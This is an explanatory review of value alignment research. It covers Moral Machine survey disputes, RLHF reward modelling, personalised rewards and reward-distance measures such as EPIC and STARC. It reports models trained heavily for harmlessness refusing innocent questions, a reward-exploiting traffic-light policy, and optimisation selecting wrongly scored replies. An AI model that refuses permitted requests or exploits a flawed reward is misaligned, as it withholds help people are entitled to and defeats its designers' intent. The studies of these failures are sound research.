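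In one survey, 2,352 people in the United States and Britain said how manufacturers should program driverless cars. Some had to choose which of two groups the car should save, and others could also choose to treat both groups equally. Of those forced to choose, 87.7 per cent favoured women over men, but 97.9 per cent of those with the extra option chose equal treatment.

Under the model's formula, a choice rate of 87.7 per cent corresponds to a gap of almost 2 between the totals, which is almost twice the worth of a whole person in the invented example. But the percentage measures how many people favour women and not how strongly, because someone who uses gender only to break a tie gives the same answer as someone who considers it vital. The Moral Machine data fit the tie-breaking explanation, since the preference for women was weak there, where other circumstances also varied.

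Equal treatment might have been popular because it was the only option that didn't mention killing. In a second study of 843 people, Bigman and Gray therefore reworded the option to say that the car should decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Large majorities still wanted the car to ignore gender (92.6 per cent), fitness (88.8) and status (84.7), but 53.1 per cent wanted it to favour people who obeyed the law. In another study, 89.9 per cent of 993 people preferred a car that considered only features of the situation, such as the number of lives, to one that also considered age, gender and status.

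Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, in *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, agree that visitors could not state a preference for equality. But they note that every dilemma varied at least two factors, so visitors who thought age irrelevant could have decided on other grounds. If millions had done this, the effect of age would have disappeared. They also consider Bigman and Gray's wording biased, because a car that treats children and the elderly equally could also be described as one that will "indiscriminately kill" both. Even the more neutral wording in the second study reduced support for equality by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions.

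Their main evidence comes from an optional page that visitors could open after a session. It had a slider for each of the nine factors, with the midpoint meaning equal treatment. The final positions for 585,531 users confirmed strong preferences for humans, for more lives, for the young and for people crossing legally. On gender, fitness, swerving, and passengers against pedestrians, the most common position was equality, which matched the weak effects in the dilemmas. The two methods clearly conflicted only on social status, where visitors had favoured high-status characters in the dilemmas but set the slider to equality.

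Each slider started at an estimate based on the visitor's own choices, so the sliders are not an independent check. Having just made 13 forced decisions, visitors may have left a slider near that estimate or tried to be consistent with their choices. Awad and colleagues found the same pattern among people who had moved the relevant slider, but the starting point could have influenced them too.

The two sides disagree less than their exchange suggests, since both find that most people don't want gender, fitness or status to matter much. They disagree mainly about age. About 80 per cent of Bigman and Gray's participants chose equal treatment in the first study, while the slider users favoured the young. Wording alone probably doesn't explain this difference, since a fall of 27 points would still leave a slight majority for equal treatment. The samples also differed, as Bigman and Gray recruited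 groups that roughly matched the two national populations.

A preference for equal treatment is hard to represent with weights on characters. A zero weight on age stops age from affecting the total, but it doesn't express the view that using age would be wrong. Like many protected values, that view is about the rule the car follows, which none of the nine factors measures. "Equal" is also ambiguous. A car that tosses a coin between one person and five gives both groups the same chance, while a car that saves the five gives every life the same weight. Paulo and Bigman point out this ambiguity and propose the concept of impartiality instead.

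### Language models facing the same dilemmas

Researchers now use these dilemmas to compare language models with people. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that larger models agree more closely with human preferences. The improvement follows a power law, so each tenfold increase in model size changes the measure of agreement by the same factor. The relationship remained after the researchers controlled for model family and reasoning ability.

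A model that agrees more closely with the average answers in the dilemmas does not necessarily make better moral judgements. One that matched them perfectly would also favour executives over homeless people, which the slider users rejected.

A model's answers may also depend on the role it is playing. *Exploring Persona-dependent LLM Alignment for the Moral Machine Experiment* (2025) examines this by assigning personas to models. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) instead varies the situation in dilemmas that set the passengers' safety against the total number of deaths. In some of them the model is a passenger, sometimes with family members or coworkers. The Moral Machine had no such relationships between visitors and characters. The instructions to the model include a statement that the experiment is hypothetical and that nobody will be harmed,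 so its answers may not predict how it would act when controlling a car.

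## Explicit values compared with a single learned reward

Developers who train language models on people's preferences usually don't name any values. They ask people which of two replies is better and fit a single score to the answers. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the three usual steps of this method, known as RLHF:

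1. Train a language model to imitate example replies.
2. Sample pairs of replies from it, have people pick the better one in each pair, and fit a reward model to their choices with the Bradley–Terry formula.
3. Use reinforcement learning to change the language model so that its replies score higher.

The third step maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[R(x,y)\big]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_1),$$

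where $R(x,y)$ is the score of reply $y$ to prompt $x$. The second term is a penalty that grows as the trained model $\pi$ moves away from the original model $\pi_1$, so that its replies stay similar to those that people judged.

Reward modelling is the second step. Its output is one number per reply, and a high number could reflect accuracy, politeness or mere length.

### An agent that is unsure of its reward

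Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced cooperative inverse reinforcement learning in 2016. It models learning from behaviour as a game in which a person and a program receive the same reward, but only the person knows what it is. The program gives each possible reward a probability and updates these probabilities as it watches the person act. The person can also teach the program by making a preference obvious. For example, a driver who wants to save fuel might take an unusually economical route. McKinlay and colleagues think the common view of value alignment as coordinating objective functions probably comes from this work.

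Uncertainty about the reward gives the program a reason to defer. Suppose it could book a ferry for the driver. It puts the probability that the driver would gain 10 units at 0.6, and the probability that the driver would lose 10 units at 0.4. Booking without asking is worth 2 units on average, and doing nothing is worth 0. Asking first is worth 6, because the driver will turn down a bad crossing. In general, if $U$ is the unknown value of an action to the person,

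$$\mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)] \;\ge\; \max(\mathbb{E}[U],0).$$

The left side is the value of letting the person decide, and the right side is the best the program can do alone. The two sides are equal when the program is certain whether the action is good, so a program that is certain of a wrong reward has no reason to ask. Asking is also worth less when the person makes mistakes. If the driver answered wrongly 40 per cent of the time, asking would be worth only 2 units, the same as booking the ferry outright.

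Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues object that this approach learns alignment only implicitly, without representing what any particular value means. They criticize rewards learned from feedback for a similar reason.

| | RLHF | Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning | Value system learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Overall comparisons | A person's actions, including teaching | Comparisons on each value, plus behaviour or overall comparisons |
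| What is inferred | One score | Probabilities of possible rewards | A shared grounding and value weights |
| Whose preferences count | Those of all labellers, pooled | Usually one person's | Those of each person or cluster |
| Main use | Training a model | Deciding how to help and when to ask | Explaining choices and acting on someone's behalf |
| New user | Same score as everyone else | New observations of that person | Same grounding, new weights |

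### Two drivers and one reward

Suppose Ana gives efficiency a weight of 0.9 and sustainability 0.1, and Ben does the reverse. Each compares every pair of the three original routes without error. The last two columns show a single Bradley–Terry reward fitted to their pooled answers.

| | Ana's total | Ben's total | Pooled reward, equal numbers of answers | Pooled reward, twice as many from Ana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
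| City route | −1.82 | −1.98 | 0 | 0.47 |
| Highway | −2.01 | −1.29 | 0 | 0 |
| Back road | −2.80 | −1.20 | 0 | −0.47 |

Ana and Ben rank the routes in opposite orders. If they give equal numbers of answers, every comparison is a tie, and the pooled reward describes someone who doesn't care which route to take. If Ana gives twice as many answers as Ben, the reward ranks the routes in her order and gets all three of Ben's preferences wrong. It also misdescribes Ana, because it gives her only a 61 per cent chance of choosing the city route over the highway, although she always chooses the city route. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, call the person described by such a reward a "mythical user".

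Ana and Ben would still agree about which route is faster and which burns less fuel, so one grounding with two sets of weights reproduces all their answers.

This solution separates the drivers' answers and names the components. Separating the answers is enough for prediction, since two unnamed rewards, one per driver, would fit the answers just as well. Naming the components helps explain why Ana and Ben differ.

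Gölz and colleagues also calculate how far pooling can reduce average utility. They assume that each person has a utility between 0 and 1 for every reply and answers by the Bradley–Terry formula with consistency $\beta$ (a different $\beta$ from the penalty's). If each person answers only one question, no method can guarantee more than about $2/\beta$ of the best possible average utility, which is one fifth when $\beta = 10$.

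Nash learning from human feedback reaches this limit. It looks for a policy that no other permitted policy beats more than half the time, without fitting a reward. RLHF's guarantee is at best about half as good, even without the penalty for moving away from the original model. With the penalty, its worst case gets exponentially worse as $\beta$ rises, or worse without bound under some ways of choosing the pairs. These are worst cases, so a real population might lose much less.

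### Named scores, clusters and principles

A reward model can return several named scores, such as helpfulness and safety, instead of one. If the scores are combined with the same weights for everyone, the model amounts to a grounding with a single value system.

*Dynamic Value Alignment through Preference Aggregation of Multiple Objectives* (Korecki, Dailisan and Carissimo, 2023) lets users set the weights on different objectives. The researchers first trained a simulated traffic light to minimise the number of stops. It kept one road on red indefinitely, because a car that never moves again adds only one stop. They then trained a separate network for each objective. Every five seconds, they polled the simulated drivers approaching the junction and used the votes to weight the objectives. This gave better overall results on speeds, stops and waiting times. The researchers wrote the objectives,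 so the study tests how to combine named objectives but not how to learn what they mean.

MaxMin-RLHF separates people into clusters without naming any values. Chakraborty and colleagues first show that a single reward can predict a minority's choices poorly, using two groups of annotators simulated by GPT-4. When the groups were the same size, the reward predicted 67 per cent of the first group's choices and 70 per cent of the second's. When the first group was ten times as large, the reward predicted 72 per cent of its choices but only 42 per cent of the second group's, which is worse than chance.

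The method learns one reward per cluster, then repeatedly finds the group with the lowest expected reward and improves the policy for that group. This produces one compromise policy for everyone, whereas value system learning can provide a policy for each cluster. In three tests judged by the second group's standards, the policy's replies beat those of the original model 60.0, 56.0 and 55.6 per cent of the time. With a single reward trained on ten times as many people from the first group as from the second, the figures were 45.1, 46.0 and 45.0 per cent. But the clustering used an even mix of the groups, and with a single reward trained on an even mix, the figures were 52.0, 54.0 and 52.6 per cent. Against this fairer baseline, the method gained 8, 2 and 3 percentage points, with only 50 test prompts.

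Preference data can also yield readable principles, like the rules that GenEth derives from ethicists' judgements. A language model could propose principles such as "prefer the more cautious answer" for researchers to test against recorded choices. But such a principle doesn't specify how much weight to give caution, and whoever applies it still has to decide which answer is more cautious.

### Personal weights on unnamed components

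Personalised reward models have almost the same form as a value system. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, write person $h$'s reward as

$$r_h(x,y)=\sum_k w_{hk}\,\phi_k(x,y).$$

The features $\phi_k$ are the same for everyone, but the weights $w_{hk}$ differ from person to person. The program learns both from overall comparisons, so nobody has to say what a feature means. For a new user, it keeps the features and fits only the weights.

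The test used simulated users who each liked or disliked 13 properties of a reply, such as its length or number of adverbs. After ten comparisons from a new user, the model predicted about 70 per cent of that user's other choices. Two language models from 2024 that received the same ten comparisons did no better than chance. A model can therefore adjust quickly to new users without named values.

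Other versions differ in what they share across users. *LoRe* (2025) learns a set of basic rewards and gives each user non-negative weights that sum to one, like the weights in a value system. *A Shared Low-Rank Adaptation Approach to Personalized RLHF* (2025) combines shared and individual adjustments to the reward model's parameters.

Results with real people are much less encouraging. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) splits each person's weights into a part common to everyone and a personal part. On 200 people from the Community Alignment data set, who had typically judged about 225 pairs each, the common part raised accuracy from 64 to 67 per cent. Removing the personal part changed accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Fitting personal weights to new users from five comparisons each made predictions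 about one point worse. Personal weights also gave no benefit on PRISM, a second data set with 1,029 people.

The method does work when strong differences exist. On 60 simulated people with opposing tastes, a reward fitted to each person predicted 91 per cent of choices, compared with 52 per cent for one common reward. The method also recovered an artificial disagreement that the researchers added to the PRISM data. They conclude that weaker preferences, or preferences the model represents differently, could still exist in the real data.

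They also found an error in *LoRe*'s released code. The code formatted rejected replies as lists, with brackets and quotation marks, and preferred replies as ordinary text, so a model could identify the preferred reply from its punctuation. Correcting the error reduced accuracy from about 98 to 59 per cent.

Another of their tests shows the effect of the rule that weights can't be negative. With one component, *LoRe* scored 51 per cent on the simulated people because it couldn't represent someone who disliked what another person liked. Allowing negative weights raised the score to 89 per cent. The rule is reasonable for safety, because few people want less of it, but not for the length or formality of a reply.

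### Why a good fit can produce a bad policy

A reward model can predict recorded comparisons well and still reward the wrong behaviour in a policy trained on it. If it gives an undeserved top score to one reply in 1,000, it will still rank nearly all random pairs correctly. But a program that generates 1,000 replies and picks the highest-scoring one will pick one of those wrongly scored replies about 63 per cent of the time.

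Reinforcement learning has a similar effect, because it makes high-scoring replies more common, including kinds that were rare or absent among the replies people judged. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, therefore warns that accuracy on those original replies doesn't guarantee good behaviour after optimisation. Experiments support this. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) finds that reward models with similar accuracy can produce policies of quite different quality, and *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) cites evidence that a more accurate reward model doesn't always produce a better language model.

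More comparisons of the original kind may not help. Ackermann and colleagues point out that if the reward model can't represent human preferences exactly, its best fit to the old replies will generally differ from its best fit to the new ones. Their remedy is to refit it during training, giving each old comparison the weight

$$\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)\,\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_1(y_w\mid x)\,\pi_1(y_l\mid x)},$$

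where $y_w$ is the reply that people preferred and $y_l$ the one they rejected. Comparisons count more if the current model is likelier than the original to produce both replies. In practice, the researchers flattened these weights heavily to keep the estimates stable.

On a summarisation task, the share of summaries that beat a reference rose from 62.9 to 73.6 per cent, as scored by a larger reward model instead of human judges. Reweighting probably accounts for only part of the gain. In a separate single run, standard training scored 59.6 per cent and the full method 71.7, but just measuring the penalty from a more recent version of the policy raised the score to 67.5.

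The other remedy is to collect new judgements as the policy changes. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) describes this as a more efficient use of a limited labelling budget than labelling a fixed data set.

Naming the values does not prevent the problem. In Firefighters, the clustering algorithm limited to a fixed set of comparisons matched most of the agents' choices but produced useless policies. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues measured hypervolume, the area of score combinations, counted from zero on both values, that at least one policy matches or beats. Policies learned from the fixed set scored 0, those from the version that collected new comparisons scored 39.0, and those trained on the true rewards scored 40.5.

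### What names make possible

The strongest argument for explicit values is that people can inspect and dispute them. A driver has little to object to when a navigation program shows only that a route scored −1.9. If the program shows an efficiency weight of 0.9, the driver can reply that they care more about fuel. They could also set the weight themselves, which they couldn't do with an unnamed component.

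Naming the values also makes it possible to correct the grounding and the weights separately. If the program wrongly rates fast roads as comfortable, its developers can correct the comfort score for everyone without asking drivers again how much they care about comfort. If Ben takes a job with strict hours, the program can change his weights and keep the grounding. With a single reward, either change would require new overall comparisons, and the answers wouldn't show which part had been wrong.

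The separation is incomplete because a correction that doubles the range of the comfort scores also doubles comfort's influence on every driver's choices. Developers would have to keep the same scale or estimate the weights again.

### Objections and replies

A label can make a wrongly learned score look trustworthy. In the Swiss rail study, the function labelled "time" often favoured the slower train once the researchers relaxed the priority on the grounding. A reader who saw only the label and its weight would have no reason to suspect the error.

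Naming components after training is riskier still, because unnamed components can be recombined without changing any prediction. Eldagla and colleagues therefore compared the whole common reward with directions for concepts such as fluency, obtained from contrasting examples written by a language model. When a different model wrote the examples, the new directions had an average similarity of 0.67 to the originals, where 1 means identical, compared with about 0.95 between directions from two halves of one model's examples. For repetition, the similarity was −0.25, slightly below the 0 that unrelated directions would have.

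Naming a component of a value system makes errors in it detectable. Researchers can ask people which train is faster and compare the answers with the "time" score, whereas an unnamed component has no stated meaning to compare against. Naming helps in this way only if someone runs the check on the kinds of options that the policy will eventually choose.

A more difficult objection is that the list may omit something important. A single reward fitted to overall comparisons can reflect a driver's love of scenery if its inputs include the view, but a model limited to efficiency and sustainability can't. One solution is to use both named and unnamed features. Barreto and colleagues note that named features, such as safety or factuality, would be easy to add to their learned ones. If the unnamed features substantially improved predictions, this would suggest that the list was incomplete. Training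 would still require value-specific labels, because without them an unnamed feature could capture part of what a named value is meant to represent.

The evidence for explicit values also comes mostly from small simulations. The tests of step-by-step decisions used at most a few dozen simulated agents. In the study of real rail passengers, the researchers generated the value labels themselves. Defenders can reply that only a simulation provides true weights to compare with the estimates, and that research on single and personalised rewards also relies on simulated judges.

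That justifies using simulations to check an algorithm, but it doesn't show that people's choices have the structure the algorithm is designed to detect. Eldagla and colleagues' method passed its simulated test but found no useful personal differences in two real data sets. Named values might work better because questions about specific values provide information that overall comparisons lack. Researchers could test this by asking the same people both kinds of question about language models' replies, then checking whether personal weights on the named values improve predictions of their later choices.

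## Testing whether a learned value system is correct

Suppose a driver's true efficiency weight is 0.65 and two algorithms estimate it as 0.60 and 0.68. The driver would choose the fast route over the frugal one only if the weight were above 0.667, so the driver takes the frugal route. The estimate of 0.60 predicts this correctly, while 0.68 predicts the fast route, even though it is closer to the true weight.

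The mistake does little harm. At the driver's true weight, the frugal route totals −1.325 and the fast route −1.35, so a program that acted on the estimate of 0.68 would choose the fast route and leave the driver 0.025 worse off. If the options were the city route, the highway and the back road, both estimates, and even one as bad as 0.20, would lead to the highway, the driver's favourite.

### Five kinds of test

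| Test | What it requires | What a good result shows | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery of weights | Known true weights | The algorithm works when its assumptions hold | Whether people fit the assumptions |
| Prediction of held-out choices | Choices kept out of training | The ranking is right for options like those tested | Errors on other options |
| Match with behaviour | Recorded or simulated behaviour | A program can imitate the agent in this setting | Different values that lead to the same behaviour |
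| Loss from acting on the estimate | The true reward, or people who can judge the results | The estimate is good enough for this task | Why a policy fails, and how it would do elsewhere |
| Distance between rewards | The true reward or a trusted stand-in | A limit on the loss, under certain conditions | Which value or weight is wrong |

An error in the weights limits the loss if the grounding is correct. Let $e^*$ be the option that is best for the agent and $\hat e$ the one that the estimated weights $\hat{\mathbf{w}}$ select. Because the estimate ranks $\hat e$ at least as high as $e^*$,

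$$\mathbf{w}\cdot\big(\mathbf{A}(e^*)-\mathbf{A}(\hat e)\big)\;\le\;(\mathbf{w}-\hat{\mathbf{w}})\cdot\big(\mathbf{A}(e^*)-\mathbf{A}(\hat e)\big)\;\le\;D\sum_k|w_k-\hat w_k|,$$

where $D$ is the largest difference between two options on any one value. For the estimate of 0.68, both weights are off by 0.03 and $D$ is 1.0 on the fast and frugal routes, so the loss can't exceed 0.06. The bound doesn't work in reverse. A large error in the weights may cost nothing, as the estimate of 0.20 shows.

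*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) orders several measures of a learned reward's accuracy from weak to strong. The weakest checks only whether the learned reward leads to an action that is best under the true reward. A stricter measure compares the probabilities of all actions, assuming that the agent chooses with some noise, and the strictest compares the rewards themselves. The weights recovered in Roadworld pass the weakest test, since they produced the right routes, but fail a direct comparison with the true weights.

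*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) describes two ways in which testing a learned reward by training a policy on it and watching the policy can mislead. The training may fail, which makes a good reward look bad. Or the reward may rank the best option correctly but the others wrongly, which doesn't show until the best option becomes unavailable.

As with language models, more accurate predictions of preferences don't always lead to better policies. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) compared several ways of learning rewards on 12 simulated control tasks. The reward models differed markedly in how well they predicted preferences, but the policies trained on them performed about equally well.

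### Which pairs to test on

An estimated weight ranks a pair of routes wrongly only if the pair's cutoff, the weight at which the preferred route changes, is between the estimate and the true weight. The accuracy score therefore depends on the cutoffs of the test pairs as much as on the estimate, as the table shows for three invented sets of pairs.

| Test pairs | Cutoffs | Accuracy of 0.60 | Accuracy of 0.68 |
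|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Half have none, because one route is better on both values; the rest are spread evenly from 0 to 1 | 97.5% | 98.5% |
| Near-optimal | Spread evenly from 0.55 to 0.75 | 75% | 85% |
| From a new city | Spread evenly from 0.64 to 0.69 | 80% | 40% |

Random pairs are an easy test because many of them compare a sensible route with a pointless detour, and any reasonable weights will rank these correctly. When Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested the simulated firefighters' value systems on random pairs, fewer than 7 per cent were close enough for their tie margin to matter. Random pairs are still useful for finding gross errors in the ranking of poor options, since a program may encounter such options while it is learning.

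Near-optimal pairs are harder because two good routes have similar totals, which usually puts their cutoff near the driver's true weight. Each mistake gives the driver only a slightly worse route, but these are the choices a navigation program has to make. Pairs from a new environment can have cutoffs anywhere, including in a range that pairs from the old roads didn't cover.

A score should also be compared with a baseline. The three pairs of routes among the city route, the highway and the back road have cutoffs of 0.182, 0.455 and 0.727, so giving both values a weight of 0.5, without any learning, would predict all three of this driver's preferences.

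The same problem affects language models. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) measured the accuracy of reward models on a public benchmark and on examples from the data used to train the language model. Benchmark accuracy was a much worse predictor of which reward model would produce the better language model, and it even correlated negatively with the language model's quality.

### Measuring the distance between two rewards

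A reward distance compares two reward functions without training a policy. Subtracting one function from the other doesn't work, for two reasons that Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) give in *STARC*. Multiplying a reward by 1,000 changes its values but not the preferences it represents, and two tiny rewards with opposite signs are numerically close even though they rank everything in opposite orders. *STARC* therefore compares rewards in three steps.

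The first step removes differences that can't affect behaviour. These include potential shaping, which moves reward between steps, and changes to the rewards for an action's possible outcomes that leave their average the same. One way to remove both is

$$c(R)(s,a,s')=\mathbb{E}_{S'}\big[R(s,a,S')-V(s)+\gamma V(S')\big],$$

where $S'$ is the random next state and $V(s)$ is the total reward that some fixed policy can expect from state $s$. The second step divides the result by its size $n$, and the third measures the distance $m$ between the two standardised rewards:

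$$d(R_1,R_2)=m\!\left(\frac{c(R_1)}{n(c(R_1))},\;\frac{c(R_2)}{n(c(R_2))}\right).$$

If the first step produces a reward that is zero everywhere, the second step doesn't change it. STARC (for "standardised reward comparison") is a family of distances, because $c$, $n$ and $m$ can take several forms. In the examples below, $n$ and $m$ are Euclidean length and distance, so $d$ ranges from 0 to 2.

In the commuter example, the fixed policy could turn left for the bridge half the time and right for the tunnel half the time. Under the true reward, the expected total reward is then −10 from the bridge entrance, −9 from the tunnel entrance and −16 from the start. The left turn's reward becomes −5 + 16 − 10 = 1 and the right turn's becomes −8 + 16 − 9 = −1. Under the shaped reward, the expected totals are −10, −12 and −16, and the two turns again become 1 and −1. Crossing the bridge or the tunnel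 becomes 0 under both rewards, so the distance between them is zero.

After the diversion, which swaps the bridge and the tunnel, the same calculation gives (2, −2) for the true reward and (−1, 1) for the shaped one. Dividing each vector by its length gives (0.71, −0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). The distance between them is now 2, the maximum. A STARC distance applies to one environment, so a researcher who expects the roads to change has to recompute it for the new ones.

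EPIC ("equivalent-policy invariant comparison"), the earlier method of Gleave and colleagues, doesn't use the environment's transition rule at all. Its first step is

$$C(R)(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S')-R(s,A,S')-\gamma R(S,A,S')\big],$$

where the researcher draws the states $S$ and $S'$ and the action $A$ from chosen distributions, independently of each other. This cancels potential shaping. The other two steps are a single formula based on the correlation $\rho$ between the standardised rewards:

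$$D_{\text{EPIC}}(R_1,R_2)=\sqrt{\frac{1-\rho\big(C(R_1),C(R_2)\big)}{2}}.$$

The EPIC distance ranges from 0 to 1. In the commuting example, suppose every combination of state, action and next state counts equally, the destination earns nothing, and the choice of action matters only at the start. The correlation is then 0.925 and the distance 0.19, before and after the diversion. EPIC detects that the two rewards could lead to different behaviour somewhere, but it can't show that they agree on the existing roads.

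### What the distances guarantee

STARC distances have bounds in both directions. Let $J_1(\pi)$ and $J_2(\pi)$ be the average totals of policy $\pi$ under the true and learned rewards. If the learned reward ranks $\pi_2$ at least as high as $\pi_1$, then switching from $\pi_1$ to $\pi_2$ loses at most

$$J_1(\pi_1)-J_1(\pi_2)\;\le\;U\,\big(\max_\pi J_1(\pi)-\min_\pi J_1(\pi)\big)\,d(R_1,R_2).$$

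There is also always a pair of policies whose loss is at least the same expression with $U$ replaced by a smaller positive constant $L$. A small distance therefore rules out a large loss, and a large distance means that a large loss is possible. The proofs assume that there are finitely many states and actions, that the agent can reach every state, and that the discount factor is below 1. The bounds hold in the environment for which the researcher computed the distance.

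A single choice among the three original routes shows how closely the distance can track the loss. Here the first step amounts to subtracting the average total. For the driver with a weight of 0.65, the totals are −1.870, −1.785 and −2.300, which average −1.985.

| Efficiency weight | City route | Highway | Back road | Distance from true | Worst loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 (true), average subtracted | 0.115 | 0.200 | −0.315 | | |
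| 0.65 (true), standardised | 0.29 | 0.51 | −0.81 | | |
| 0.60, standardised | 0.18 | 0.60 | −0.78 | 0.15 | 14% |
| 0.68, standardised | 0.35 | 0.47 | −0.81 | 0.07 | 7% |

The last column shows the most that the driver could lose when the program chooses between two policies, as a share of the gap between the best and worst routes. A policy may pick routes at random. For example, the estimate of 0.68 ranks the city route equal to a policy that takes the highway 90.5 per cent of the time and the back road otherwise. The driver would lose 0.036 by getting the city route, or 7 per cent of the 0.515 gap. The distance can favour 0.68 even though that estimate fails on the fast and frugal routes, because the distance doesn't cover those routes.

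Gleave and colleagues proved an upper bound for EPIC. If $\pi_1^*$ and $\pi_2^*$ are the best policies under the true and learned rewards, then

$$J_1(\pi_1^*)-J_1(\pi_2^*)\;\le\;\frac{16K\,\|R_1\|_2}{1-\gamma}\,D_{\text{EPIC}}(R_1,R_2).$$

$\|R_1\|_2$ is the size of the true reward. $K$ measures how well the transitions used for the comparison cover those that the two policies make. It must be large enough that, at every step, no transition is more than $K$ times as frequent under either policy as it is in the comparison. If the comparison omits a transition that one of the policies makes, no $K$ is large enough and there is no guarantee. With adequate coverage, the bound also holds in untested environments.

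The constant can be very large. With a discount factor of 0.99, $16/(1-\gamma)$ is 1,600. If the comparison covers all transitions evenly, the proven upper bound on $K$ is the number of states squared times the number of actions, or about 10 million for a problem as large as Firefighters. So although the theorem shows that the loss approaches zero as the distance does, its bound is rarely useful at a distance such as 0.1.

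Skalse and colleagues also object to measuring the loss against the size of the reward. A reward can contain large numbers even though all policies earn nearly the same total, so a loss that is small relative to those numbers may be most of the difference between the best and worst policies. They prove that EPIC gives no upper bound on the loss relative to the range of achievable totals, and no lower bound. Gleave and colleagues had already observed that no distance can give a lower bound for arbitrary environments, because if the next state were always random, every policy would do equally well and a wrong reward would do no harm. STARC avoids this objection by using the transition rule, which makes its distance zero in that case.

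### Tests of the distances

Gleave and colleagues tested EPIC in a simulated maze where a point has to get round a wall to reach a goal. They trained policies on several rewards, in the original maze and in one with the wall moved. Each return is a policy's total under the true reward, and values closer to zero are better.

| Reward | EPIC distance, random movements | EPIC distance, mixed movements | Return, original maze | Return, changed maze |
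|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.00 | 0.00 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Learned from reward labels | 0.04 | 0.03 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Learned from pairwise comparisons | 0.07 | 0.06 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, states only | 0.57 | 0.40 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, states and actions | 0.78 | 0.89 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
| "Mirage" | 0.02 | 0.40 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

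For the four learned rewards, a small distance coincided with a good policy, even in the changed maze. The two rewards from adversarial inverse reinforcement learning also show that an imitating policy can do well even when the reward learned alongside it is poor. The method's imitating policies scored −5.4 and −5.1, about as well as a policy trained on the true reward, but new policies trained from scratch on the same learned rewards failed.

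The researchers designed the Mirage reward to defeat the test. It matches the true reward except near one spot behind the wall, where it gives a higher reward than at the goal. Random movements rarely reach that spot, so the measured distance between the two rewards was only 0.02. Mixing random movements with an expert's raised it to 0.40, because the expert gets around the wall and the random movements then stray from the path. Tests of this kind, including watching a trained policy, cannot detect errors in situations they don't cover.

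Skalse and colleagues compared the distances on 49,152 pairs of random rewards in small random environments. The correlation with the loss from optimising the wrong reward was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.856 for a comparable STARC distance and 0.782 for DARD. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) introduced DARD, which uses the transition rule to avoid evaluating a learned reward on transitions far from its training data. Skalse and colleagues object that impossible transitions can still influence DARD.

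STARC distances are harder to estimate in large environments. In a simulated robot arm task, Skalse and colleagues estimated a distance of about 0.90 between two equivalent rewards, when the true distance was 0. They attribute the error to noise, which adds up because the formula sums absolute values. The estimates were not useful as measurements, but they were useful for ranking, since they still put five rewards in the expected order.

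Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025) introduced SRRD, the most recent of these distances, in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*. Most data sets contain only a small share of the transitions that EPIC averages over. In a 10 × 10 grid there are at least 10,000 conceivable transitions, but an agent that moves one square at a time can make fewer than 400. In a small example with eight states, they generated many shaped versions of one reward, which EPIC's first step should make identical. With every transition available, the results had a standard deviation of 0. With a third missing it was 2.84, and with 77 per cent missing it was 7.36. SRRD bases its averages on the transitions in the data, and its results varied less.

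Nyanhongo and colleagues prove an upper bound on the loss for SRRD. They also dispute the claim that STARC distances are easy to compute, because calculating $V$ can take about as much computation as training a policy, and reward distances are meant to avoid that training. The disagreement is partly about scale, since $V$ is easy to calculate for a few hundred states and hard to calculate for a robot with cameras.

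### Errors that cancel out

All these tests can miss a wrong grounding if errors in the weights compensate for it. In the earlier example, a researcher scored "sustainability" as the average of the time and fuel scores. A program with that grounding and compensating weights reproduces the driver's totals exactly. It therefore predicts every choice, matches all behaviour and loses nothing, and its EPIC and STARC distances from the true reward are zero.

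As before, asking whether the highway or the back road is more sustainable exposes the error. The error matters once the program uses the same grounding with other weights. For a driver who cares only about sustainability, it would choose the highway over the back road, even though the highway scores worse on fuel (−1.2 against −1.0).

Researchers can also apply a reward distance to each value separately, if they have a reliable score for that value. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) did something similar for language models trained to be both helpful and harmless. It scored the trained models on each objective with a second reward model not used in training. When harmlessness had a large weight, the models refused to answer innocent questions, including one about the health benefits of yoghurt. The harmlessness score used in training rewarded these refusals, but the second score penalised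 them.

The fault affected every training method in the comparison, so ranking the methods by the original score would not have revealed it. It also didn't appear on a second data set, where the requests really were harmful and refusing was correct. So testing a value separately works only if the test includes cases where the right and wrong meanings lead to different answers. The second scorer is also a learned model and could have its own faults.

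### When nobody knows the true weights

For real people there are no true weights to compare with, so the evidence has to come from the people themselves. The simplest check is whether the learned ranking agrees with a person's judgements. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, turn this into a score called the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient:

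$$\sigma=\frac{P-Q}{\sqrt{(P+Q+X_0)(P+Q+Y_0)}}.$$

$P$ is the number of pairs that the person and the reward rank the same way, and $Q$ is the number they rank in opposite ways. $X_0$ is the number of pairs that only the reward ties, and $Y_0$ is the number that only the person ties. The score runs from −1 for complete disagreement to 1 for complete agreement. Potential shaping doesn't affect the score if the options in each comparison have the same starting conditions.

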